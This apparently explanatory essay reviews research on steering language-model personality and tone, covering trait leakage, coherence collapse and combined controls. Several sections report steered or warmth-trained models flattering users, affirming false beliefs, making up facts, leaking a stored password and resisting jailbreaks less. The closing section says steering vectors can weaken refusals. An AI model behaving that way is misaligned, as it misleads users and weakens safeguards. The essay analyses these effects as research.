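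Their explanation is that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. To pass as Marie Curie, a model has to recall facts about her life and work, and steering in one fixed direction apparently doesn't retrieve them. In the remaining category, formatting, steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting at capital letters.

The table's ranking is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with Bas and Novak's results. When they varied the strength, stock characters and formatting reached the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. If the ranking does hold, it would be encouraging for a warmth control, since warmth is a disposition.

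Steering produced much worse text than prompting. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100, against about 88 for prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. The steered model often displayed the trait without addressing the user's question.

These averages cover "all trials", and the study tested strengths up to 20, where little of the text was coherent. If the averages include those strengths, they mix results from sensible and excessive settings. Prompting has no equivalent of a strength of 20, so the comparison probably exaggerates what a developer would lose at a sensible setting.

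A developer can also raise the limit by using more data. In a test with a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before the quality of the text collapsed. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (r = −0.045), so there is little reason to look for examples that are further apart.

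### Amplifying a trait does more damage than suppressing it

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist who expects every effort to fail. Each test used 200 replies, and they averaged the results over five runs.

Amplifying a persona and suppressing it both reduced coherence, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths and more steeply under amplification. This held for all six personas in both models. The paper's explanation is that suppression moves the model towards neutral replies, which it writes often, while amplification moves it towards text it rarely writes.

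If they are right, the risk of breakdown depends on how unusual the resulting behavior is. The baker's "less warmth" setting would be safer than "more warmth" as long as it led to neutral replies. A setting that made a naturally friendly model openly hostile would also produce unusual behavior, and might break the text just as quickly. Izawa and colleagues didn't test that, since their suppressed models were becoming neutral.

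Standard ability tests mostly failed to detect the collapse. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within 0.5% for every persona except hallucinating, even at strengths where the model could no longer write a sensible reply, because choosing an option takes almost no writing. Perplexity rose about equally in both directions in Qwen, so it didn't show the asymmetry, although it did better in Llama. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed. A developer who ran only these tests could approve a warmth setting that made the model produce nonsense.

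### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to steer. It carries the output of every earlier layer, so a vector taken from it is likely to include material unrelated to the trait, and raising the steering strength amplifies that material too.

The researchers looked for the place in the model where a persona first appears. Each layer contains several attention heads, small components that bring in information from earlier tokens. In both models, the direction of the persona vector changed abruptly after the heads of one layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed steady. The researchers calculated how much each head in that layer contributed to the persona, and three stood out, which they call style modulation heads. In Llama, they used the same three heads for every persona. In Qwen, they did so for every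 persona except hallucinating, for which they steered three heads in the previous layer.

To check that the high-scoring heads mattered, the researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the output of those heads to zero, layer by layer. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Switching off randomly chosen heads had no such effect on the persona.

They then compared steering these heads with steering at other points in the model. For each point, they calculated the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or higher. For humour in Qwen, this score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the residual stream at the end of the layer, where researchers usually steer. Across six personas and two directions, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

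The exceptions in Llama were all attempts to amplify evil, sycophancy or hallucination. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, while steering the residual stream midway through the layer, just after the heads' output was added, scored 56.3. Amplifying these harmful personas through the heads also sometimes lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores more than using the residual stream did. Harmful behaviour may depend on more of the model than style does.

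It isn't clear how well the method will work on larger models. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but spread over several layers. Gemma's text stayed coherent even when they steered the combined output of all the heads in a layer until the trait reached its maximum. Some models may need stronger steering than others before their text breaks down.

Other methods can strengthen a trait further before the text breaks down. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) adjust the steering strength for each input according to how far its activations already lie within the familiar range, and report that the text stays coherent. The trained control from Jin and colleagues reached average trait scores of 75 to 86 with coherence at 75 or higher, compared with 42 to 68 for ordinary vectors.

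### Why another study found almost no damage

Blas and colleagues calibrated strength in units of the gap between two sets of statements. They reported "negligible effects on fluency" up to the strongest setting they selected, which seems to contradict an average coherence of 49.3.

Much of the difference probably comes from the range of strengths tested. Blas and colleagues stopped raising the strength once average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level, or once more than 5% of answers fell below 90% of it, so their range couldn't include much loss of fluency. When they later tested evenly spaced strengths within the range, only 32 of about 1,300 combinations of model, trait, direction and strength failed the check. The finding still matters, because steering within this range was strong enough to beat prompting in most of their models, but it doesn't conflict with a collapse at higher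 strengths. Bas and Novak went up to a strength of 20, while a vector built in much the same way had already ruined the recycling advice at 2.5, though in a different model.

The length of the answers matters too, since the fluency tests covered only about 50 words per answer. At a strength of 1.5, the recycling reply opens with a line about "compostable sarcasm" and a buffet of vegetables, but its first 50 words are readable English. It starts repeating "like" endlessly only later, so a 50-word limit would have cut it off before the worst part. One reply is weak evidence, but Blas and colleagues also mention that they had to adjust the strength by hand to keep essays and other longer texts fluent.

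The two groups also measured different things. Blas and colleagues used a small classifier trained to recognise acceptable English sentences. At a strength of 1.0, the recycling reply recommends labelling the bins as though doing a bad impression of Tony Stark. That advice is grammatical, so a grammar classifier might well accept it, but the LLM judge gave the whole reply 45.6 because it assessed it as an answer to the question.

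The LLM judge may mark down some personas just for being silly, since it gave the unsteered recycling tips only 78.3 although they were readable. Izawa and colleagues checked the judge against three people, who agreed with it 91.7% of the time about which of two replies was more coherent. But every pair contained one reply that had scored above 80 and one that had scored between 10 and 30. A gap that large is hard to miss, so the check gives little evidence about whether a drop from 88 to 75 is meaningful.

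None of these studies scored the same replies both ways, so they can't show exactly how much each difference contributes. My best guess is that range explains most of the gap with Bas and Novak, while length and measurement matter more for the gap with Izawa and colleagues.

### Fluent text from a changed character

Under the scoring guide that Izawa and colleagues gave their judge, a completely incorrect answer, such as something a mean person might say, can still score 100 for coherence. A model can therefore give nasty advice and still get a high coherence score.

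Blas and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a short essay about the film *Finding Nemo* and applied a vector for sadism during the middle part. In the essay, Marlin, the anxious father who crosses an ocean to find his son, becomes "a master of manipulation and control" who enjoys the suffering of others. The sentences are grammatical and follow on from one another. The researchers present the essay as a success, and it does demonstrate fluent steering, but it would mislead a reader who hadn't seen the film.

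Coherence can even improve as an undesirable trait gets stronger, as it did slightly when Jin and colleagues made Qwen more sycophantic. If the baker's adviser behaved the same way, the replies that flattered her most about the lease would also score highest for coherence.

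## How adjusting one trait moves others

A business that makes its AI adviser less flattering probably still wants it to be friendly. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered a model against sycophancy, its sycophancy score fell from 85.0 to 46.0. Its warmth score fell almost as much, from 61.5 to 26.5, although they had not targeted warmth.

Steering towards warmth didn't raise sycophancy, which stayed at 84.5. But this is weak evidence that developers can raise warmth safely, because warmth rose by only 4.5 points and sycophancy was already high.

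### Why traits move together

Leakage is what one would expect if the steering vectors for two traits point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For two vectors v and f,

cos(v, f) = (v · f) / (|v| |f|)

The top line, v · f, multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths.

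In the two-number example, the warmth vector v was (3, −1). Suppose the flattery vector f is (2, 1). Then v · f is 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5, the lengths are 3.16 and 2.24, and the cosine is about 0.71. Adding v at a strength of 1 moves the activations 3.16 units towards warmth and 0.71 times as far, or 2.24 units, towards flattery. The baker asked only for warmth, but adding this vector always adds some flattery too.

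Pushing the model toward warmth could also leave other traits unchanged or reduce them. If the direction for caution about money were (1, 3), its cosine with the warmth direction would be 0, and the push would not change the model's position on caution. If the direction for bluntness were (−1, 2), the cosine would be −0.71, and the model would become less blunt.

One remedy is to remove the overlap, but this weakens the push towards warmth. The part of v that lies along f is (2, 1), and subtracting it leaves (1, −2), which is at right angles to flattery. Adding (1, −2) moves the activations only 1.58 units towards warmth, half as far as before. Doubling the strength would restore the warmth, but the total push would then be 4.47 units instead of 3.16, and large pushes damage text.

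Experiments on the Big Five support the worry about weaker steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering became substantially less effective when the researchers forced all the trait directions to be at right angles. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found that forcing right angles can weaken steering and doesn't eliminate the effects on other traits. All three also worked on the earlier paper, so the two results aren't fully independent.

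If leakage persists when the vectors no longer overlap, overlap can't be its only cause. The layers after the steered one transform the change in complicated ways and may mix the traits again. Some traits also involve the same behaviour, so a reply that stops praising the baker's plan will probably sound less warm, however the software produced it.

Ogasawara and colleagues got a partial improvement by giving each trait its own coordinate, so that software could set one without changing the others. When they adjusted a model toward less sycophancy and more warmth at the same time, warmth fell from 61.5 to 30.0 with ordinary vectors, but only to 43.0 with separate coordinates. Sycophancy ended at 51.5 with both methods. They attribute the remaining loss of warmth partly to an intrinsic link between the two traits.

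### How much real trait vectors overlap

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 indicates a lot of overlap. Feng and colleagues measured cosines between vectors for the two ends of each Big Five trait, and *ORBIT* (2026) did the same for tones of voice.

| Pair of traits | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | Feng and colleagues |
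| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 | Feng and colleagues |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 | Feng and colleagues |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | *ORBIT* |
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | *ORBIT* |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 | Feng and colleagues |

Feng and colleagues call their vectors "approximately orthogonal", meaning roughly at right angles. That description doesn't fit the pairs in the table well, although other pairs overlapped much less. The researchers suggest that the overlaps reflect associations in the training text, which tends to portray calm people as reliable and outgoing people as impulsive. Because of such a stereotype, a developer who made the baker's adviser more outgoing might also make it sloppier with her figures.

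The overlap depends on how researchers find the directions. Frising and Balcells fitted theirs to the questionnaire scores of fictional characters and found Big Five axes that were nearly at right angles to each other. Side effects can also vary with the method. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), two methods targeted the same kind of hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, but one reduced another kind of hallucination and the other worsened it. So a developer can look up the side effects of a particular warmth vector in a particular model, but not those of "warmth" in general.

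Training can also create new leakage. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour and checked for a second, unrelated one. The second behaviour never appeared in the original model at any layer or strength tested. After fine-tuning had linked the two, steering towards the first also produced the second. Each condition used only ten questions with one reply each, so the test could have missed a rare effect in the original model. Even so, a developer who updates a model should probably repeat any leakage tests along with the calibration.

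### From overlap to behaviour

Feng and colleagues also tested how much leakage an overlap of 0.60 produces. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with the "nervous" vector alone, and an LLM judge scored the replies out of 100 for both nervousness and carelessness.

| Strength of "nervous" | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At a strength of 2, nervousness had risen by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. At a strength of 1, carelessness had risen 24% as much as nervousness, so a single percentage doesn't describe this leakage very well. Carelessness rose steadily, by 7.7 points for each unit of strength.

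Judging by the geometry alone, carelessness should have risen far more. If the two vectors are about the same length, a strength of 2 on "nervous" moves the activations towards "careless" by 1.2 times the length of the careless vector. Adding the careless vector at a strength of only 1 had raised carelessness to 84. Either the lengths differ a lot, or the rest of the nervous vector counteracts the carelessness. For instance, a nervous adviser may well double-check the rent. A cosine can be a reason to test for leakage, but it can't replace the test.

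Feng and colleagues describe the side effect as small and predictable. It is small compared with the change in nervousness, but carelessness still ended at more than six times its starting level, which would matter to a business deciding whether to release the control.

In another experiment, the researchers found almost no leakage. They held "outgoing" at a strength of 1 and moved "compassionate" from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1, a change close to the measurement uncertainty. They got similar results at five neighbouring layers. They treat this as proof that the traits are causally independent, but the experiment covers only one pair out of many, and a different pair had leaked in their own data. The same test on "outgoing" and "careless" would have been more useful to a developer, but they didn't run it.

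### What a leakage score measures

Blas and colleagues covered more ground. At each strength in their 13-model experiment, they measured all of the Big Five traits and not just the one they were steering. From these results they calculated one leakage score per model:

λ = ⅕ Σᵢ ( ¼ Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| ), with j ≠ i

Here i is the steered trait and j is one of the other four. Mᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two traits' scores as the steering strength changes, averaged over steering towards i and steering away from it. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a negative correlation counts the same as a positive one. The score was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B, 0.6 in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, and 0.7 in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 12B.

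These numbers measure something different from the 18% in Feng and colleagues' test, so the gap between them isn't necessarily alarming. Blas and colleagues describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but a correlation measures only how regularly two things move together, not how far. If extraversion rises from 1 to 5 and openness from 3.00 to 3.09, both in ten even steps, their correlation is a perfect 1, although no reader would notice the change in openness.

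Two other choices affect the score. Blas and colleagues kept only trends that were roughly straight, with an R² of at least 0.75. Any two trends that straight, measured over the same steering strengths, must have a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most -0.5, so the filter raises the score. Averaging the correlations from the two steering directions can lower it. For example, if anxiety rises whenever the software strongly raises or lowers extraversion, one correlation is positive and the other negative, and they can cancel out.

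The share of trends that passed the filter may be more useful than λ. About 96% of the trends in steered traits were roughly straight, compared with 56% in unsteered traits. The side effects were therefore much less regular than the intended effects, so a developer who had measured leakage at full strength couldn't safely assume half as much at half strength.

Blas and colleagues also compared the side effects with the Big Two, a theory of human personality which holds that agreeable people tend to be conscientious and emotionally stable, and that extraverted people tend to be open to new experience. For each of four pairs of traits, they counted a model as matching the theory if steering either trait, up or down, moved the other in the predicted direction.

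| Pair of traits | Expected in people | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Rise together | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Move oppositely | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Rise together | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Move oppositely | 1 |

That makes 24 matches out of 52, or 46%, and no model matched on all four. The test is strict, because four random signs would all be right only one time in 16. So the models seem to have picked up part of the human pattern. But steering a model towards anxiety rarely made it less conscientious, as the theory predicts it should.

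It isn't obvious that a model's traits should correlate the way people's do. Among the 94 people in *ActTraitBench* (2026), extraversion correlated at −0.44 with neuroticism and 0.39 with conscientiousness. These figures compare different people, so they don't show how one person's other traits would change if their extraversion suddenly rose, which is closer to what a trait control does. The human pattern is still a fair guide to what users will expect. The baker would probably be less surprised by an outgoing adviser who is also relaxed than by one who is also anxious.

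### Using several controls at once

Feng and colleagues adjust a model's traits through arithmetic on steering vectors. They multiply a vector to change a trait's intensity, add vectors to combine traits and subtract a vector to suppress one. They also use such sums to readjust the model's personality at every turn of a conversation.

Researchers tested the effects of adding and subtracting traits using a Big Five questionnaire whose items they had rewritten as everyday situations. Adding "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

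The side effects also added up. At a strength of 1, "inventive" alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points and "nervous" alone raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum, and the two intended traits lost less than a point each. If this held generally, a developer could measure the side effects of each control once and calculate those of any combination. But this is one combination at moderate strength, and the two intended traits barely affected each other when steered alone.

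Overlapping vectors are harder to combine. In *ORBIT*, the vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine of 0.46. If each is one unit long, adding both moves the activations 1.46 units towards each trait, so the reply may be more casual and more empathetic than requested. "Concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45, so adding two unit-length vectors for them moves the activations only 0.55 units towards each. If the concise vector were three times as long as the expert one, the sum would point slightly away from "expert". *ORBIT* found that trait vectors differ a lot in length, and that the trait with the longest vector changes from layer to layer.

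Steering at several layers creates a further problem. Researchers normally compute each vector from the activations of an unsteered model, but adding an extraversion vector at layer 12 slightly changes the activations from that layer onwards. A neuroticism vector computed for layer 18 of the unsteered model may then no longer point towards neuroticism in the steered one. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* warns that the effects of such steering can compound, moving the activations further from their natural range.

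Earlier attempts to combine traits by simply adding their steering vectors gave mixed results, according to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026). Its own experiments combined vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). Addition worked reliably once each vector was applied at a suitable layer and strength, and it worked better the closer the vectors were to perpendicular. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) avoids addition by computing a separate vector for each combination of traits. That is reasonable for a few fixed personalities but impractical for sliders, since five traits with three positions each already make 243 combinations.

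A written prompt also affects a model's traits and may override other adjustments. Frising and Balcells found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode their steering vectors. Those vectors had limited influence on open-ended text to begin with, so stronger ones might be harder to override. If prompts also override trait controls in commercial products, a user who moves a warmth slider could see little change because the company's hidden instructions already demand a brisk tone.

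### Training each vector to expect the others

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* proposes Sequential Adaptive Steering, a method to address shifted activations. The researchers developed it on Llama 3 8B and also tried it on a Mistral and a Qwen model of similar size.

They begin with about 10,000 text samples for each Big Five trait, half showing a high level of the trait and half a low level. For each trait they choose the layer where the high and low samples are easiest to tell apart. Their measure of this is the Fisher ratio, which is

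(μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

The numerator is the squared difference between the averages of the high and low groups, after reducing each sample to one number. The denominator measures how much the samples in each group vary around that group's average. The ratio is large when the groups are far apart and each is tightly clustered.

The researchers then train a simple classifier on that layer's activations to separate high from low levels of the first trait. They use its weights as the steering vector for that trait.

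The second trait's classifier trains on activations from both the ordinary model and the model steered by the first vector at random strengths. Any feature the two traits share therefore varies randomly between samples, so the classifier learns to rely on other features. The third trait's classifier trains on activations shifted by the first two vectors, and so on. The resulting five vectors overlapped much less than vectors trained separately. Among the separately trained vectors, for example, extraversion and openness were highly correlated.

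Finally, the researchers set a safe operating range for each slider. To find the top of the range, they raise the strength and keep the setting with the highest trait score among those where perplexity is less than 50% above normal and F1, their measure of answer quality, falls by less than 25%. The bottom is the lowest strength that produces a statistically significant change in the trait.

They tested the method by asking for three changes at once: more extraversion, more neuroticism and less agreeableness. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

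| Method | Extraversion (aim: up) | Neuroticism (aim: up) | Agreeableness (aim: down) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Randomly chosen layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved all three traits by a useful amount, while separately trained vectors barely moved them and nearly tripled perplexity. The choice of layers mattered at least as much, because steering at random layers had almost no effect except to lower extraversion slightly.

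The paper's main comparison, a chart of all five traits, leaves out the separately trained vectors. The researchers explain that these vectors make the text collapse before the traits move much, and the table's figures, which come from a secondary experiment, mostly support this. But the chart should have included this baseline because it is the method a developer would otherwise use. Instead, it compares the new method with a fine-tuned model that barely differed from the original. A baseline can also do badly because it was poorly tuned, and the success of plain addition in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* suggests that the choice of layer and strength makes a big difference.

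The researchers acknowledge that the safe strength for each trait shrinks as more traits become active. With three sliders active, perplexity was 46% above normal and F1 was down by 23%, both just inside the limits they had set for a single trait. A product with five sliders would therefore need limits that tighten as the user moves more of them. Otherwise, a user could badly degrade the text while keeping every slider within its marked range.

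The model also wrote at most 20 tokens in response to each questionnaire statement, and its instructions asked for a natural sentence about itself. An answer like "I worry about most things" earns a high neuroticism score, but it doesn't show whether the model would sound anxious in 400 words about a bakery lease, or whether text of that length would be coherent. The chart suggests that openness and conscientiousness stayed roughly the same, but the evidence for this is also one-sentence self-descriptions.

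### Which pairs of traits survive together

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* is the broadest study of combinations. It audited 53 traits and classed each as natural (already strong without steering), steerable or intractable.

The classes follow the model's training fairly closely. All nine traits of a good software agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of 17 traits that a therapist might show to be desirable, and those seven included all six that were natural in both models. Steering produced its largest gains in traits like hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination, so the traits that can be adjusted most are often ones that a business has little reason to offer controls for.

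To study how traits combine, the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 general traits. They added both vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5, the highest in the study. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its highest score when steered alone. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20 points.

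| Type of pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

A third of the pairs made up of two steerable traits collapsed, and no other pairs did. The researchers conclude that natural traits act as anchors. When a natural trait clashes with a steerable one, the steerable one may disappear, but the model doesn't lose both.

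This result follows partly from the definitions. A natural trait has to fall well below the model's ordinary behaviour to collapse, while a steerable trait only has to slip back towards it. The comparison also includes only three natural traits, which account for all 51 pairs in the first two rows, and other natural traits might be less robust.

The strength of the vectors is a bigger concern. A humour vector at 2.5 alone reduced another Qwen model to repeating "like", and here the researchers added two vectors at 2.5 in the same layer. Some of the 40 destructive pairs may therefore have failed because the text broke down rather than because the traits were incompatible. The three categories depend only on trait scores, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. At a strength of 1, Feng and colleagues' "inventive" and "nervous" vectors combined almost perfectly. Repeating the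 171 pairs at 1 would show how many of the clashes a developer would meet at an ordinary setting.

### Maps and sliders

The audit concludes that trait controls should be pictured as a map, not as sliders, because traits do not all have a full range or move separately. Some were already near the top, some did not move, and 107 of the 171 pairs lost at least one of their traits at full strength. A map would show where a particular model stands by default, which traits can move from there and which ones interfere with each other.

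That is good advice for choosing which controls to build, but sliders can still be useful. Most of Blas and colleagues' controls responded almost linearly within their working ranges, which is enough for a slider that adjusts one trait. The audit also leaves much untested. It covers only pairs of traits, in one model, at one layer and one strength, and the same 19 traits would form 969 groups of three.

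It also covers only half of each slider, because the researchers steered towards traits but did not systematically steer away from them. In Feng and colleagues' tests, traits that already scored near the top were easy to lower. A strength of −1 lowered "calm" from 96.1 to 54.8, "dependable" from 93.5 to 68.9 and "compassionate" from 90.8 to 71.8. A "less warmth" slider could therefore work well on a naturally warm model, but neither study tested whether reducing warmth would also lower "dependable".

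## What tone adjustments do to accuracy, honesty and safety

Suppose the baker tells her adviser that she has had a miserable week and thinks the money from her bread subscriptions is tax-free. She is wrong about the tax, and the adviser should say so at every warmth setting. If more warmth makes it more likely to agree with her, the control changes what the model asserts as well as how it sounds. That would be a worse failure of profile consistency than an outgoing adviser also being a bit careless, and it would contradict OpenAI's statement that changing ChatGPT's personality should not affect its abilities or safety rules.

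### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models from 2024 to sound warmer and then counted their mistakes. The models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. The training changed the models' weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The study didn't test adjusting warmth while a model is running, so it is direct evidence about training a warm persona but only indirect evidence about a warmth slider.

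The training data came from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy, then checked a random sample of 50. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

Each model then answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, which is large relative to the original rates. For example, most chatbots will call it a myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but the Oxford Internet Institute's project page for the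 study (2026) describes a warm model that might call coughing "an interesting response".

The study's abstract reports a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points. That range doesn't match the average for any of the four tasks, so it presumably describes particular models under harder conditions.

The researchers created these harder conditions by adding a sentence or two to each question. Some additions expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or how much was at stake. Others stated a wrong answer, for example when a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London.

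| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several regressions, one of which puts the gap for unmodified questions at 6.8 points, so small differences between the rows mean little. The effect of sadness is too large to dismiss for that reason, but anger and happiness had no significant effect on the gap.

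The choice of baseline affects how large the increase sounds. The first version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared the 11.9 points for sadness with 6.8 and reported that the gap had nearly doubled. The published version compares the same figure with 7.4 and reports a 60% increase.

Warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. But sycophancy explains only part of their inaccuracy. The accuracy gap between the warm and original models was already about 7 points when the user offered no opinion, and it grew to 11 when the user stated a false belief. Warm models also did worse on trivia questions, which contain no user opinion to agree with.

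Standard tests would have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and a set of maths problems, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Whether to sign a lease has no definite answer, unlike the questions in the main tests. But the researchers found early evidence that warm models also affirm users more often when asked for personal advice, including when they shouldn't. The baker's tax question is closer to the main tests, and because she mentions a miserable week, it belongs in one of the table rows with the worst results.

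### Colder training and warm prompts

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the extra errors might not have come from warmth. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This cold training changed error rates by between a 3-point increase and a 13-point decrease. The cold models had lower error rates than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

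This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because the cold replies were also more direct, and directness alone could improve accuracy. The comparison is least controlled for GPT-4o, because its cold version became unstable in training and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

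The researchers then put the warmth instructions in a system prompt, without changing the weights. This part of the study comes closest to a trait control. Accuracy fell again, but by less, and not consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops came when users stated false beliefs, up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama.

If ChatGPT's Warmth menu works by adding text instructions, the prompt experiment is a reason to worry about it. We can't estimate the size of the effect from that experiment, because OpenAI's instructions and current models differ from those tested. The study also didn't test a steering vector. Ogasawara and colleagues did steer a model towards warmth, but its warmth rose too little to show whether steering has the same effect.

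### Joy, anger and personality

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also used PsySET to check whether steered models remained trustworthy. They used TrustLLM, a collection of tests of truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering it towards joy or anger had these effects:

| Test | Joy | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false premise in a question | Worse | Worse |
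| Resisting jailbreaks | Much worse | Somewhat worse |
| Avoiding toxic language | No worse | Worse |
| Avoiding stereotypes and bias | Worse | Little change |
| Protecting private information | Worse | Modestly better |

On most of these tests the joyful model did more harm than the angry one, the opposite of what most people would expect. Making the model joyful with a prompt instead of a vector also lowered its resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers attribute this to the joyful model's strong tendency to cooperate with the user.

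In one privacy test, the model manages a database of phone passwords, and an outsider asks for Jessica's. The unsteered model gives the outsider her password. The model steered toward joy does the same and calls it a wonderful moment. The model steered toward anger refuses and swears at the outsider.

The angry model gave the right answer, but anger probably hadn't improved its judgement about privacy. The researchers suggest that it gave terser replies and refused more readily, which would make it leak less. It also disapproved of harmless things, such as a roommate opening a juice box while the user slept in another room.

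Steering a model toward anger can make its language much more toxic. In one printed example, a classifier scored the angry reply 0.91 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the joyful reply and 0.41 for the reply without steering. These scores are for single replies chosen as an illustration.

False premises caused trouble for both the angry and the joyful model. In the printed examples, each model avoided the user's mistake but made up a different one. One question assumes that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak developed Google. The angry model rejects this, then names "Larry Mullen" as a founder and calls the other founder an idiot. Another question assumes that Apple made the first smartphone, and the joyful model credits a Motorola phone that doesn't exist.

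Some of the failures may be scoring errors. TrustLLM uses other language models as judges for some tests, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that these judges often misread emotional answers. Asked about crime in Berlin, the joyful model talked at length about happiness after the fall of the Wall, and the judge did not detect that the answer was meant to correct a stereotype. Scripts that accept only "yes" or "no" also mark a correct answer wrong if the model adds an excited explanation. A user might also find such an answer unclear, but that is a less serious fault than prejudice.

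Personality steering had scattered effects, most of which a developer couldn't have guessed from the name of the trait. A vector for agreeableness made the model agree with stereotypes more often, and conscientiousness reduced toxic language. Prompting for openness improved privacy awareness, while fine-tuning for neuroticism weakened resistance to jailbreaks. Because these effects came from different methods, it is hard to tell whether the trait or the method caused each one.

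The sample answers also include personal advice, where the model's verdicts changed. One user asks whether to keep paying a struggling cousin's tuition fees. The unsteered model recommends an open conversation about money and a look at scholarships. With conscientiousness turned up, the model warns about the risks of financial dependence, and with it turned down, the model tells the user to keep paying. Another user feels anxious about their career and asks whether to start learning a language. The unsteered model is in favour, but with neuroticism turned either up or down, the model recommends waiting or at least hints at it. These are single replies, and chance could account for some of the differences, but a model that failed the bakery test would give replies like these.

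### How steering can weaken refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal has its own directions in activation space, and a steering vector that points partly against one of them makes the model less likely to refuse. This is another case of leakage, and no business wants its tone settings to affect whether the model refuses harmful requests.

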